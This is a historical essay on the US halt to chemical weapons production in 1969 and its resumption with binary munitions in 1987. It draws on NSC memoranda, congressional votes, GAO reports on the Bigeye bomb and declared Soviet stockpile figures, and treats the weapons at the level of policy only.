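# The US halt to chemical weapons production in 1969 and its resumption in 1987

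## What did the United States give up in 1969, and what did it keep?

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons and would never use chemical weapons first. He kept the chemical stockpile, about 30,000 tons of toxic agent, for retaliation. But the country made no new lethal chemical munitions until December 1987, when production resumed with a new type of artillery shell. Production stopped again in 1990. In 1993 the United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction.

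### The weapons and the rules before 1969

A chemical weapon is a munition that harms through the toxicity of a chemical. The American stockpile held mustard, a blistering agent from the First World War, and two nerve agents, GB (also called sarin) and VX. A biological weapon spreads living organisms that cause disease. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the interagency report behind Nixon's decisions, most chemical agents act fast enough for use on a battlefield, but an attacker has to deliver large quantities. Biological agents take effect only after an incubation period, but a small amount can infect people across hundreds of square miles, and the disease may spread beyond those it first strikes. Toxins, such as the one that causes botulism, fall between the two classes because living organisms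 make them but they are not themselves alive.

The main international rule was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but leaves states free to make and store them. The United States had signed it, but the Senate had never consented to ratification. Franklin Roosevelt promised publicly in 1943 that the country would not use gas first but would answer a chemical attack with chemical weapons. An internal directive of 1959 permitted the use of chemical and biological weapons wherever they would make the armed forces more effective, if the President agreed. The government rescinded that directive in 1963 and did not replace it with a comprehensive policy.

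All the chemical munitions in stock in 1969 were unitary, meaning that the army stored them already filled with the lethal agent or filled them from bulk supplies of it. A binary munition keeps two less toxic components apart, and they form the lethal agent only after firing or release. An accident in a depot or on a train would therefore be far less dangerous. Ordinary chemical firms could also supply the components under contract, so the government would not need a large plant to handle nerve agent. Binary munitions were still in development in 1969, and the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group expected them in 1974 at the earliest.

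### Accidents, Vietnam and the call for a review

Accidents made the storage and transport of chemical weapons a public issue. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah after the Army released VX from an aircraft in a test at the nearby Dugway Proving Ground. The Army was also sinking old chemical munitions at sea, and its plans to carry more of them across the country by rail alarmed members of Congress. In July 1969 nerve agent leaked from munitions on Okinawa, the Japanese island then under American administration, and the public learned that West Germany hosted similar stocks. The Senate voted 91 to 0 for a public health review of any plan to move lethal agents within the country or test them in the open air.

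The war in Vietnam led to a separate dispute over tear gas and herbicides. American forces had used the tear gas CS there since 1965, and purchases reached four million pounds in fiscal year 1969. They also sprayed herbicides to strip cover and destroy crops. The US government held that the Geneva Protocol did not cover either practice, but most governments that had considered the matter disagreed about tear gas. Meanwhile, Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone, and the Soviet Union had proposed a single treaty against both chemical and biological weapons, so American diplomats needed a position.

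Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review, according to documents in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Henry Kissinger, the President's national security adviser, commissioned it as National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). Laird's department delivered its contribution late. Kissinger's Review Group received a first version at the end of October and sent it back. The summary of decisions held by the Nixon Library (2019) shows that the group asked for changes, including a definition of an adequate capability for chemical retaliation. The final version of 10 November recorded that the agencies had no consensus on that point.

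The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group estimated that chemical stocks in Europe came to about 97 tons of ground munitions for each of the five American divisions committed to NATO. If the other NATO divisions had to share them in a longer war, each division would have about five tons and would need about eight tons a day. National Security Council staff observed that a stockpile of this size was large enough to attract criticism but too small to be effective. Critics of the chemical programme argued that nuclear weapons already deterred a chemical attack, and that the nuclear threat might be more believable without a chemical option. Supporters answered that a nuclear reply could be far out of proportion and a conventional one too weak, while a chemical reply would force the attacker's troops to wear the same masks and heavy clothing as the troops they had attacked. They also argued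 that the stockpile provided leverage in arms control negotiations, an argument that returned in the 1980s.

By this stage, every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to limit the biological weapons program to defensive research. The Council staff found no clear military use for lethal biological weapons, since they were hard to control, slow to work, and would add little in an all-out nuclear war.

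### The meeting of 18 November

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of the National Security Council meeting that considered the report. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, first argued for chemical deterrence. He said no one had ever started chemical warfare against a nation that had the weapons, and cited Italy's war in Africa and Egypt's intervention in Yemen. He argued that neither side would gain from gas if both could use it, so the country needed a "modest deterrent capability" with some stocks stationed abroad. On biological weapons, he said the Chiefs' official view was that the country should keep its stockpile and the option of production. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start work in 30 days, but if it closed, reactivating it would take two or three years.

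The President's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, doubted that the biological stockpile could be used for retaliation. An attack might take two weeks to become apparent, a biological reply might take another two weeks to work, and nobody knew how far an epidemic would spread. He accepted that chemical weapons had deterrent value and thought a chemical reply better than a nuclear one. He added that binary munitions would make chemical weapons less dangerous to move. Kissinger's briefing paper had already recommended much the same course. It proposed limiting the biological program to defensive research, keeping a chemical capability that included the stocks in Germany, and making a pledge of no first use that covered incapacitating chemicals. Including incapacitating chemicals gave up little, because the only such agent in stock was, as Kissinger told the meeting, "lethal to anyone without two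 nurses".

Wheeler soon conceded that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and said they would like a minimal defensive programme. Time's *Banning the Germs*, published the following week, described the President as rebuffing the generals, which overstates the disagreement. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum* (1969) had been drafted by 17 November, a day before the meeting, and the draft already provided for sending the Geneva Protocol to the Senate.

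Laird's argument for separating chemical and biological weapons was political. He said that people who opposed biological weapons went on to oppose chemical ones too, and that treating the two as a single subject was a "bad trap" for a Secretary who had to defend the chemical programme. He wanted to keep chemical weapons as a deterrent and renounce biological weapons, which he thought did not deter. Nixon agreed: "We have mixed CW and BW together and should get them separated." The minutes do not record Nixon saying outright that giving up biological weapons would protect chemical ones, so this motive remains partly an inference, though a well-supported one. Mauroni likewise concludes that Nixon meant to keep and modernise chemical weapons while ending the biological programme. On 9 December Laird was still complaining in writing to colleagues that government papers used the joint abbreviation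 "CBW".

### What Nixon decided

The formal decision is the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), known as NSDM 35, which Kissinger signed on 25 November. Its clauses come to this:

| Clause | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | An end to the joint term "chemical and biological warfare" |
| 2a | A chemical programme to deter chemical attack, and to retaliate if deterrence fails |
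| 2b–c | No first use of lethal chemical weapons, as before; the same pledge for incapacitating chemicals |
| 2d | Tear gas and herbicides outside the pledge |
| 2e | The Geneva Protocol to go to the Senate, with a statement that it does not cover tear gas or herbicides |
| 2f | Existing overseas stocks allowed to remain, except on Okinawa |
| 3a–b | Renunciation of all biological warfare, lethal or incapacitating |
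| 3c | Biological research for defence only, including the offensive study that defence requires |
| 3d | Secretary of Defense to recommend how to dispose of biological stocks |
| 3e | Support for the principles of the British draft treaty on biological weapons |
| 2g–i, 3f–h | Safety controls, intelligence on other states and an annual review for each programme |

The United States gave up its biological weapons, but on chemical weapons it only made a promise about their use, most of which it had made before. The biological programme it gave up was also small. It cost about $36 million a year, and Wheeler measured its stockpile in pounds, while the chemical stockpile ran to thousands of tons.

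The memorandum did not mention toxins, and officials soon disagreed about whether they counted as chemical weapons, which the United States was keeping, or biological weapons, which it was giving up. Nixon ordered a further study on 31 December. According to Mauroni, at a Review Group meeting in January a Navy captain from the State Department had to explain to Kissinger what a toxin was and how it differed from a nerve agent. Nixon renounced toxins as well on 14 February 1970. Britain then added toxins to its draft convention, which led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention bans both biological and toxin weapons but has no inspection system.

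Destroying the biological agents took longer to arrange. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) put the cost at $11.5 million. The plans were to sterilise or burn the agents where they were stored. Stocks meant for use against people were at Pine Bluff, and those meant for use against crops were at Fort Detrick in Maryland, Rocky Mountain Arsenal in Colorado and an Air Force base in California. Most of the work took place in 1971 and 1972. Laboratories kept small quantities for defensive research. The Defense Department said it did not need the Pine Bluff production plant or the Fort Detrick laboratories for its remaining programme, and looked for other agencies to take them over.

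### Did Nixon order chemical production to stop?

Many later accounts add a halt in chemical weapons production to Nixon's 1969 decisions. Senators referred to one when they debated binary munitions in 1982. *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that wanted new weapons, says the United States stopped production in 1969 "in the hope that the Soviet Union would also". The Association of the United States Army made a similar case in *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser* (1986), which called the pause a "17-year moratorium" that had worked against a treaty.

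NSDM 35 contains no order to stop producing chemical weapons, and neither does the written statement Nixon issued the same day. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) told the press about first use, the Geneva Protocol and the end of the biological programme, but did not mention chemical production. DuBridge had suggested at the Council meeting that the announcement should say the country would destroy dangerous chemicals and was moving to binary weapons. Neither the statement nor the remarks included this, and even DuBridge's version would have described a change in the type of weapon more than an end to production.

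Production had already stopped by the time of Nixon's announcement. Sources date the last manufacture of VX to 1968 or 1969. Two weeks before the announcement, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that no plant was making chemical agents for military operations, that the services were buying no delivery systems, and that the government planned no further agent production until binary agents became available. Decisions on new purchases were on hold pending the review. The proposed budget for fiscal 1970 included no money to buy lethal chemicals and $57 million for tear gas and its weapons.

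The reason for waiting appears in the October summary by National Security Council staff. Laird's office recommended a retaliatory capability, research concentrated on binary agents, and no production until binary weapons were ready. A year later, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group also attributed the policy to the Secretary of Defense, who it said "has taken the position" that the country should make no lethal agents until it had fully developed binary munitions. The group's report is the most telling document on the question because it reviewed how agencies had carried out the President's decisions, going through NSDM 35 term by term. It was the obvious place to cite a presidential decision to end production, if there had been one. The group did mention "budget constraints and policy restrictions," which could mean several things, as reasons for buying no offensive equipment,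 but it identified no presidential ban.

Congress also restricted procurement, though more narrowly than some officials remembered. In *Chemical Weapons Limitations*, a State Department memorandum written after July 1972 in connection with a later study, NSSM 157, Sloss told the Acting Secretary of State that Congress had prohibited the use of fiscal 1969 or 1970 funds to procure lethal chemical munitions, and that the administration had not asked for any since. According to the more exact summary of legislation in the 1970 annual review, the military procurement acts for fiscal 1970 and 1971 barred money for systems designed to deliver lethal chemical agents unless the President certified to Congress that the purchase was essential to national security. The President could therefore have lifted the restriction himself. The first act became law on 19 November 1969, six days before Nixon's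 announcement, and the restriction applied at first to purchases his administration had no plans to make.

Sloss recommended that the United States unilaterally declare its intent to curb production, and he presented this as a new initiative. This is further evidence against an earlier order, because the proposal would have been odd if Nixon had already done this in 1969. The Joint Chiefs were resisting a treaty that would ban production because they hoped to keep the binary programme. Sloss also noted that the existing stocks would remain usable for several decades, which made it easier to leave the plants idle.

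Another Heritage Foundation paper, *Deterring Chemical War*, matches the documents of 1969 and 1970 more closely. According to the paper, the Army decided to stop making unitary munitions to calm public fear about their hazards, while technical advances promised safer ones. The two motives were related, since safety was a large part of the appeal of binary munitions.

On this evidence, the production halt began as a decision within the Defense Department to wait for a better weapon when the old ones had become a political liability. Nixon may have given a spoken instruction that went unrecorded, but there is no sign of one in the decision memorandum, his public statements or the 1970 review. The idea of a deliberate moratorium suited people who later argued that American restraint had failed, because they could present a procurement delay as an offer that Moscow had refused. The government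 remained legally free to make chemical agents. The Army kept its nerve-agent plants in lay-away, and the 1970 review estimated that VX production could resume in nine months and GB production in about a year.

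## What kept production stopped, and how did it resume in 1987?

The Defense Department had stopped making chemical munitions while it waited for binary ones. The Army had a binary artillery shell ready for a production decision by 1974, but production did not resume until 16 December 1987, at Pine Bluff. The halt continued because, at different times, Congress refused money and made the existing weapons hard to move, the President's advisers disagreed about whether new weapons were worth having, and the Carter administration left them out of its budgets while it pursued a treaty.

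### Limits on moving and buying the weapons

The procurement act of November 1969, which restricted spending on delivery systems, also set rules for moving lethal agents. As codified in the U.S. Code's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2012), it required the Secretary of Defense to determine that a shipment was necessary for national security and send the details to the health secretary for review. He had to adopt the precautions the reviewers recommended unless the President overruled them, notify Congress at least ten days ahead and warn the governor of each state on the route. Open-air tests required 30 days' notice. The President could suspend the 1969 rules in a declared war or national emergency. An act of January 1971 barred the Army from shipping its Okinawa munitions to the United States. Sloss thought that in peacetime the procedures would "virtually ensure legal and political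 obstruction" of any movement.

None of these rules forbade production, but they affected the argument over it, because a stockpile that the Army could hardly move was a poor deterrent for Europe. Supporters of binary munitions concluded that the country needed weapons safe enough to transport, while State Department officials saw little future for the programme and thought the United States would lose very little by accepting limits on it.

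### The agencies' reviews, 1972 to 1974

Even Laird, who had defended the chemical programme in 1969, favoured a treaty by July 1972. He wrote to Secretary of State William Rogers that a ban on production and transfer would not affect American capabilities, since domestic opposition already made it unrealistic to expand them, and that it would restrain other countries. The NSSM 157 study then compared possible treaties. A second study, NSSM 192, asked whether to buy binary munitions, and its interagency working group circulated the *Paper Prepared by the National Security Study Memorandum 192 Ad Hoc Group* in June 1974. The agencies took these positions:

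| Agency | NSSM 157, 1972–73 | NSSM 192, 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Limit stocks but allow production | Buy binary munitions |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Ban production and transfer | Rely on existing stocks for now, keep the binary option open, no production ban |
| State Department | Ban production and transfer | Rely on existing stocks while seeking limits |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Ban stockpiles too, but willing to accept a production ban | Rely on existing stocks and seek a production ban |

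The Defense Secretary's office had turned against a ban, probably because the binary shell was now close to production and a ban would have kept the department from buying it. All the agencies accepted that nobody could reliably verify a ban inside the Soviet Union. The arms control agency wanted one anyway, partly to discourage other countries from acquiring chemical weapons. Sloss had acknowledged the main objection, that an unverifiable chemical treaty might set an awkward precedent for the nuclear arms talks.

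Meanwhile the Defense Department asked Congress for $5.8 million to establish a binary plant at Pine Bluff. The department wanted approval early because the plant would take a long time to build, but it agreed not to spend the money until the President had decided on production. The request passed in committee, but the full House removed the money on 7 August 1974 by 218 votes to 186. National Security Council staff then advised that the country was unlikely to obtain a significant binary capability, given the mood in Congress. They also saw a possible advantage in a production ban, which would legally limit Soviet programmes in an area where American programmes were already constrained.

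### How both sides used the same stockpile

In 1974 the United States held about 22,400 tons of chemical agent that it did not plan to discard. By weight, this was more than the 18,000 to 20,000 tons that the Joint Chiefs had earlier estimated all American forces needed.

About 11,000 tons of this was in bulk containers, however, and the Army had no quick way of loading it into shells or bombs. That left some 11,400 tons in filled munitions. The Chiefs estimated that each division would need eight tons a day, so 15 divisions would need 120 tons a day and the filled munitions would last them 95 days, slightly longer than the 90 days the military planned for. But the stock contained the wrong mixture of weapons. Munitions for aircraft would run out after about 30 days and one important type of artillery shell after 45, so the NSSM 192 Ad Hoc Group estimated that the stockpile could give full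 support for only about 30 days.

Only 440 tons were in Germany, enough to supply 15 divisions for less than four days at the same rate. More could start to arrive by air in five to ten days, but that would use a quarter of the Air Force's strategic airlift. Delivery by sea would take about 60 days.

The Joint Chiefs cited these shortages as the reason to buy binary munitions. The State Department and the arms control agency questioned the assumptions used to calculate them. They said that nobody had presented an analysis to support the figure of eight tons a day, and that the 15 divisions would not all be in Europe until 70 to 80 days after mobilisation. They also thought that better masks, clothing and shelters might reduce the number of munitions required.

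The Army could have addressed the shortage of filled munitions without producing new agent. Loading nearly all its bulk nerve agent into shells and bombs would have given 13 to 15 divisions in Europe enough for 90 days. The Defense Department estimated that filling munitions from existing bulk stocks would cost $200 million to $400 million, compared with $333 million for the binary programme it was planning. The case for binaries therefore depended heavily on their being easier to move and to station abroad, but the group expected strong opposition in allied countries to stationing more chemical weapons there.

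### Certification and the Carter years

On 7 October 1975 Congress extended the certification rule to binary munitions. The U.S. Code provision barred spending on their production unless the President certified that it was "essential to the national interest" and sent Congress a full report. A President who wanted the weapons now had to publicly declare them necessary and then obtain the money.

Neither Gerald Ford nor Jimmy Carter issued a certification. According to Biddle's *Restocking the Chemical Arsenal* (1981), both administrations were anxious not to upset the treaty talks in Geneva or distract the NATO allies from weapons that Washington considered more important. Congress repeatedly refused Army requests for new chemical weapons, and after a policy review the Carter administration left the weapons out of its budgets for fiscal 1979 to 1981. It did spend more on protection, and in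 1977 the United States bought as much defensive equipment as in the previous five years combined.

The Army wanted to request money for the plant again in the 1981 budget. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, ordered a study, which found that neither the State Department nor the arms control agency would support the plant, because it would hurt negotiations with Moscow. The Pentagon withdrew the request. But the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and refugees were reporting gas attacks. In May 1980 Representative Richard Ichord, a Missouri Democrat, cited Afghanistan when he added $3.15 million for the plant to a military construction bill. The House passed the bill without debating the item.

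Carter had not requested the plant, and his Secretaries of State and Defense wrote to members of Congress that it was "premature". In September the Senate rejected, by one vote, a proposal from Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, to wait for a policy review. It then approved money for the plant by 52 to 38. Both chambers had now approved the funding, though in 1974 the House had refused to fund a plant that the Pentagon wanted. Carter did not try to reverse the decision.

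On 8 February 1982, President Ronald Reagan certified that production was essential to the national interest. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. to resume production of chemical weapons* quotes his letter, in which he gave the lack of a verifiable ban as a reason to modernise the stockpile and predicted that the decision would provide "strong leverage" for negotiating one. This met the main condition of the 1975 law, but Congress refused to fund production for the next three years.

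### The contest in Congress

Congress controls defence spending in two stages, with an authorisation act that sets out what the Pentagon may buy and an appropriation act that provides the money. In 1983 the Senate split evenly over binary munitions at both stages, and Vice President George Bush broke the ties in favour of production in July (Christian Science Monitor, *Senate backs request for making nerve gas*) and November (Press, *Cash for nerve gas*, 1983). The House had left the money out of its own bills, and the final legislation did not fund production.

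The authorisation act of September 1983 set terms for a restart. The Army could prepare a production line and buy parts for the shells, but it could not produce complete munitions before October 1985, and the President would have to certify the need again. The act counted only final assembly and filling as production, so the Army could accumulate components before that certification. For every binary shell or bomb it made, the Army had to permanently disable one serviceable unitary shell. A 1985 law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions*, ordered the destruction of the old stockpile but allowed the Secretary of Defense to defer part of it if binary munitions were significantly delayed.

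Congress also required a bipartisan commission to examine the whole question. Walter Stoessel, a retired ambassador, chaired the eight-member Chemical Warfare Review Commission. In his *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Final Report* (1985), Reagan wrote that it had met for two months, heard more than 75 people and visited commanders and allies in Europe. The commission found that the existing stockpile was not an effective means of retaliation, and that binary munitions would be safer, deter more credibly and help arms control negotiations.

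Four Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee immediately rejected the report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Chemical Weapons Urged by Reagan Panel*, they pointed out that no commission member was on record against binary weapons, while four, including former Secretary of State Alexander Haig, had acknowledged strongly favouring them. Stoessel defended the commission's work but conceded that its members had felt short of time because the White House had not finished appointing them until mid-March. *Chemical Warfare* (1987), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, later concluded that the commission had not complied with the federal law on advisory committees. The commission's report is therefore better evidence of the administration's case than of what a neutral panel would have found.

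Later in 1985 Congress approved partial funding but withheld $21.7 million for the artillery shell until October 1986. According to the Heritage Foundation, the money would be released only if the Pentagon reported on tests of the Bigeye, a planned binary bomb, and NATO both adopted the American programme as a formal "force goal" and approved production of the shell. NATO's Defence Planning Committee accepted the force goal on 16 May 1986, although the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark openly opposed it. Critics replied that the committee's acceptance was not enough. West Germany was willing to receive binary munitions in a crisis, but no ally had agreed to store them in peacetime.

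Opposition did not follow local interests closely. Senator David Pryor, who led an attempt to stop the programme in May 1985, represented Arkansas, the state that would host the plant. His amendment failed by 46 votes to 50, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 90* (1985), an entry in a database of congressional roll calls. The main steps from 1983 onwards were:

| Date | Step | Result | Source |
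|---|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | House considers removing $114.6 million for binary munitions | House refuses the funds | Voteview |
| July 1983 | Senate authorises $130 million for shells and bombs | Tie, broken by Bush | The Christian Science Monitor |
| November 1983 | Senate votes to appropriate $124 million | 46–46, broken by Bush | Press |
| 22 May 1985 | Pryor amendment in the Senate | Fails, 46–50 | Voteview |
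| 19 June 1985 | House votes on Ike Skelton's change to a plan to block procurement until 30 September 1987 | Passes, 223–196 | Voteview |
| 24 October 1985 | House Appropriations Committee votes to delete all chemical weapons funds | Passes narrowly | Los Angeles Times |
| 16 May 1986 | NATO committee considers the force goal | Accepted | Heritage Foundation |
| 13 August 1986 | House votes on John Porter's plan to delay procurement until 1 October 1987 | Passes, 210–209 | Voteview |
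| 15 August 1986 | House votes on a motion to drop Porter's amendment and several others | Fails, 163–247 | Voteview |
| 19 May 1987 | House votes on Dante Fascell's plan to bar assembly of binary weapons in fiscal 1988 | Fails, 191–230 | Voteview |
| December 1987 | Production resumes at Pine Bluff | | Time |

House and Senate negotiators settled the 1986 dispute with a compromise that allowed limited production, and the House left it largely intact in a May 1987 vote. Reagan sent Congress one certification in 1986 and, according to the Reagan Library (1987), sent the one required for final assembly of the shells on 16 October 1987. That was about two weeks after the date to which Porter had wanted to delay procurement, so his side came close to getting its timetable even though it lost the argument over whether to produce the weapons.

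### What had changed since 1974

American officials grew more alarmed about Soviet chemical forces but learned little about the size of Soviet stocks. In the 1973 Middle East war, Western analysts found that Soviet-supplied Egyptian vehicles had air filters to protect their crews on a contaminated battlefield. After 1979 the United States accused Soviet forces of using nerve agents and mustard in Afghanistan (Congressional Research Service 1983). But Harold Brown, Carter's Defense Secretary, told senators there was "no decent estimate" of the Soviet stockpile.

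The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan clearly helped get the plant through Congress in 1980, since Ichord cited it and the Pentagon had already dropped its request. It explains the later votes less well, because many opponents of binary munitions also believed in a Soviet threat. In a March 1982 letter reprinted in the Congressional Record (1982), 12 senators from both parties expressed concern about Soviet capabilities and argued that the money should go to protective equipment. Dave Durenberger, a Minnesota Republican who signed it, told the Senate that Soviet allies were using chemical agents against refugees' home communities in Asia. He still voted against the new weapons because he thought the existing stockpile could force Soviet troops into protective suits.

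The two sides disagreed about how badly the stockpile had aged. In 1974 the NSSM 192 group had expected most munitions to remain usable through the 1980s, but warned that the Army might retire some of their launchers. By 1982 the Army had withdrawn its multiple-rocket launchers, which left the chemical rockets useless. An Army colonel said that more than 20 percent of the existing weapons would fail if used. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a government consultant on chemical weapons, told the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Binary Chemical Weapons* (1983) hearing that every lot of nerve agent in the heavy artillery shells had the Army's highest rating. He said that maintaining an old shell would cost $20 to $30, while a binary shell would cost at least $550.

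Meselson also disputed how many shells the Army needed, a question that was still as unsettled as it had been in 1974. He calculated that only about 5 percent of artillery rounds had to be chemical to keep enemy troops in protective clothing. That came to roughly 250,000 shells for a month of war in Europe, and he believed the Army already had that many.

By 1987, Congress had tied the new binary weapons to the removal of old ones. The Pentagon had planned in 1974 to replace old stocks rather than enlarge the total, and the laws of 1983 and 1985 made this an obligation. Senator Jake Garn of Utah, where many of the old munitions were stored, told Meselson that he agreed the country had plenty of chemical weapons and wanted binaries only as a replacement. The binary munitions themselves were no safer in 1987 than they had been on paper in 1974, and some of the practical claims for them had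 weakened. The Army told Congress in 1982 that a binary shell's shipping weight would be 40 percent lower than that of the old kind. When the *Army Times* asked for the calculation, the Army found that it had left out the fuse, canisters and packaging, and that the binary shell was 6 percent heavier.

Party control alone also doesn't explain the restart. Winning the Senate in 1980 helped Reagan, but even with a Republican majority, the 1983 votes there ended in ties. By the time production began, Democrats controlled both chambers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests*, moderate and conservative Democrats joined Republicans in May 1987 to preserve the compromise, the same day the House defied the administration on nuclear and anti-satellite tests. Reagan's persistence mattered because he kept asking for the money after Congress had refused it, while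 Carter had stopped asking.

The money could not legally be released without allied consent, so NATO's decision removed an obstacle. But it did not produce a secure majority, and the House voted for delay three months later. Even the laws that allowed production reflected doubts about deployment. An act of 4 December 1987 stated that the old munitions should stay in Europe unless binary ones replaced them on a European ally's soil, and no ally had accepted any binary munitions in peacetime.

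Bush's vote broke the Senate ties, and a group of Democrats willing to accept limited production decided the House vote of 1987. The conditions in the laws suggest that supporters had to accept delay, the destruction of old weapons and a requirement for NATO's approval to win a majority. Roll calls cannot establish whether any particular member changed sides because of Soviet forces, leaking munitions or the commission's report. The House that voted in May 1987 was also newly elected, and its vote was on a different proposal from the one that had passed by a single vote the previous August.

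## Did resumption answer the Soviet threat or help bring about the 1993 treaty?

Supporters of binary munitions claimed that the Soviet Union had built up its chemical forces while the United States held back, and that new American weapons would persuade Soviet leaders to accept a ban. Historians can now check much of the first claim against later disclosures. The second is harder to test because it depends on what Soviet leaders were thinking, but the order of events rules out its simplest form.

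### How large was the Soviet stockpile?

The Heritage Foundation wrote in 1983 that Moscow had answered the American halt with an "unprecedented buildup". Reagan's staff had already prepared to make the same argument in public. *Soviet Union*, a folder of White House papers from January 1982 in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, includes a draft statement that the Soviet Union had produced chemical weapons steadily for 13 years and now held several hundred thousand tons of them. The draft gives no source for the figure. The folder also includes a publicity plan that advised ambassadors to seek statements from foreign leaders blaming Moscow for the buildup.

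American officials had little basis for estimating the size of the Soviet chemical stockpile. In 1974 the National Security Council staff wrote that they did not know the size or location of Soviet stocks or production plants. In May 1982 Meselson told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the Soviet stockpile might be larger or smaller than the American one, and that nobody knew whether the Soviet Union had added to it significantly since the American halt. He still thought it prudent to assume a substantial threat. Even the Heritage Foundation acknowledged that estimates of the chemical share of Soviet munitions ran from 5 to 30 percent.

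Analysts could see Soviet chemical defences much more clearly. The Soviet army had tens of thousands of specialist chemical troops, trucks for decontaminating tanks, and vehicles with filtered air. This equipment would be useful both to an army that planned to use gas and to one that expected a chemical or nuclear attack.

Moscow first declared the size of its stockpile in December 1987, putting it at no more than 50,000 tons of agent. American intelligence agencies still believed in July 1990 that the amount was much larger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. But GAO (1994) reported that the Soviet government in December 1989 and Russia in October 1993 both gave a lower figure, 40,000 metric tons in seven places. Russia declared about the same amount under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and international inspectors verified its destruction.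 The American stockpile was about 31,000 tons, so the declared Soviet stock was 30 to 40 percent larger, depending on whether the American figure is in metric or short tons.

Part of the gap between 40,000 tons and several hundred thousand may exist because the White House draft referred to tons of weapons, while the declarations counted only the agent inside them. By Meselson's averages, an American heavy artillery shell held 10 pounds of agent and had a shipping weight of 150 pounds. At that ratio, 40,000 tons of agent would fill 600,000 tons of shells. The draft's figure may therefore have been defensible as a rough weight for munitions. But a reader who compared it with the usual American figure of 30,000 tons, which was for agent, would have concluded that the Soviet stockpile was around ten times larger than the American one.

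### Soviet production and research during the halt

The size of the Soviet stockpile does not show when Moscow made it, and the advocates of binary weapons were closer to the truth about the timing. In April 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country had stopped making chemical weapons, which implied that it had made them until then. A plant at Novocheboksarsk, on the Volga, had produced a nerve agent similar to VX since 1972. Soviet production therefore continued through most of the American halt.

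Soviet chemists also developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, in a secret programme that began in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at the institute responsible, helped make the programme public in 1992, and the Russian authorities arrested him. In 1994, a year after Russia signed the Convention, the GAO reported US government concern that Russia was developing new binary weapons.

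The American halt did not necessarily cause Soviet production during the pause. Soviet planners had probably decided to build a plant that opened in 1972 before they could know how long the halt would last. The United States was also openly developing binary munitions throughout the period, so Soviet leaders had little reason to see the halt as an offer of mutual restraint. Still, the halt did not bring about similar Soviet restraint.

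### Did binary munitions fill the gap?

The Pentagon planned three binary weapons: the artillery shell, a rocket warhead, and the Bigeye bomb for targets far behind the front. Only the shell reached production, although the Bigeye was the most relevant to the shortage of aircraft munitions that planners had identified in 1974.

In April 1983 the GAO, Congress's auditor, completed a review of existing information on deterrence, Soviet and American capabilities, binary weapons and their effect on disarmament talks. It found that most arguments about chemical warfare had no empirical basis. It also judged the American weapons system not very reliable, because so little was known about how it would work, and noted that the Pentagon was requesting a large sum while many questions were unanswered.

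The auditors then spent several years studying the Bigeye. GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1986) examined the chemical and developmental tests to see whether the bomb was ready for production. The bomb did not meet its technical specifications, the test results were inconsistent, and the criteria for success were ambiguous. The auditors concluded that operational testing, meaning trials under something like combat conditions, should stop until the bomb met its specifications.

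Congress required the Pentagon to address four of the main problems, and in September 1987 the GAO received the Pentagon's response, a collection of further test reports. Reagan certified in January 1988 that producing the Bigeye bomb was in the national interest. GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1988), published that May, reported that the Pentagon had rejected the GAO's concerns about unrealistic test missions and had often redefined the criteria for judging results. John Krings, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, told Congress that interim results showed the bomb was "not operationally suitable", according to the Deseret News' *Bigeye Nerve Gas Bomb Unreliable, Tester Says*.

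Two more reports followed in August 1989. The first, GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1989), found that the Pentagon had changed one requirement without explaining the change to Congress and had classed several failures as "non-tests". The second covered the operational tests, in which the bomb met one criterion but failed those for accuracy and overall reliability. The GAO calculated a reliability considerably lower than the Pentagon's estimate. A panel reporting to the head of the GAO heard the Pentagon's response to the findings on developmental testing and sided with the auditors.

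Military commanders still wanted the Bigeye. The Department of Defense's *Report on Plans for Modernizing a Substantially Reduced Binary Stockpile* (1989) called it the key binary weapon for deterrence worldwide, but Congress had twice refused money to start production. The department judged that the short-range shell alone could not be a sufficient deterrent. Its plans for all three weapons would have produced about 6,600 tons of agent by 2000, while the Joint Chiefs wanted 8,238. The remaining procurement would have cost about $2.7 billion. Each shell now cost $852, about 55 percent more than Meselson had quoted in 1982.

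Even the shell programme ran late. According to GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990), Congress appropriated $224.2 million for a classified number of shells between fiscal 1986 and 1990. The main component supplier fell behind schedule, and a new plant at Pine Bluff was almost a year late. The Army also had trouble obtaining one ingredient because the only two American firms that made enough of it refused to sell it for weapons.

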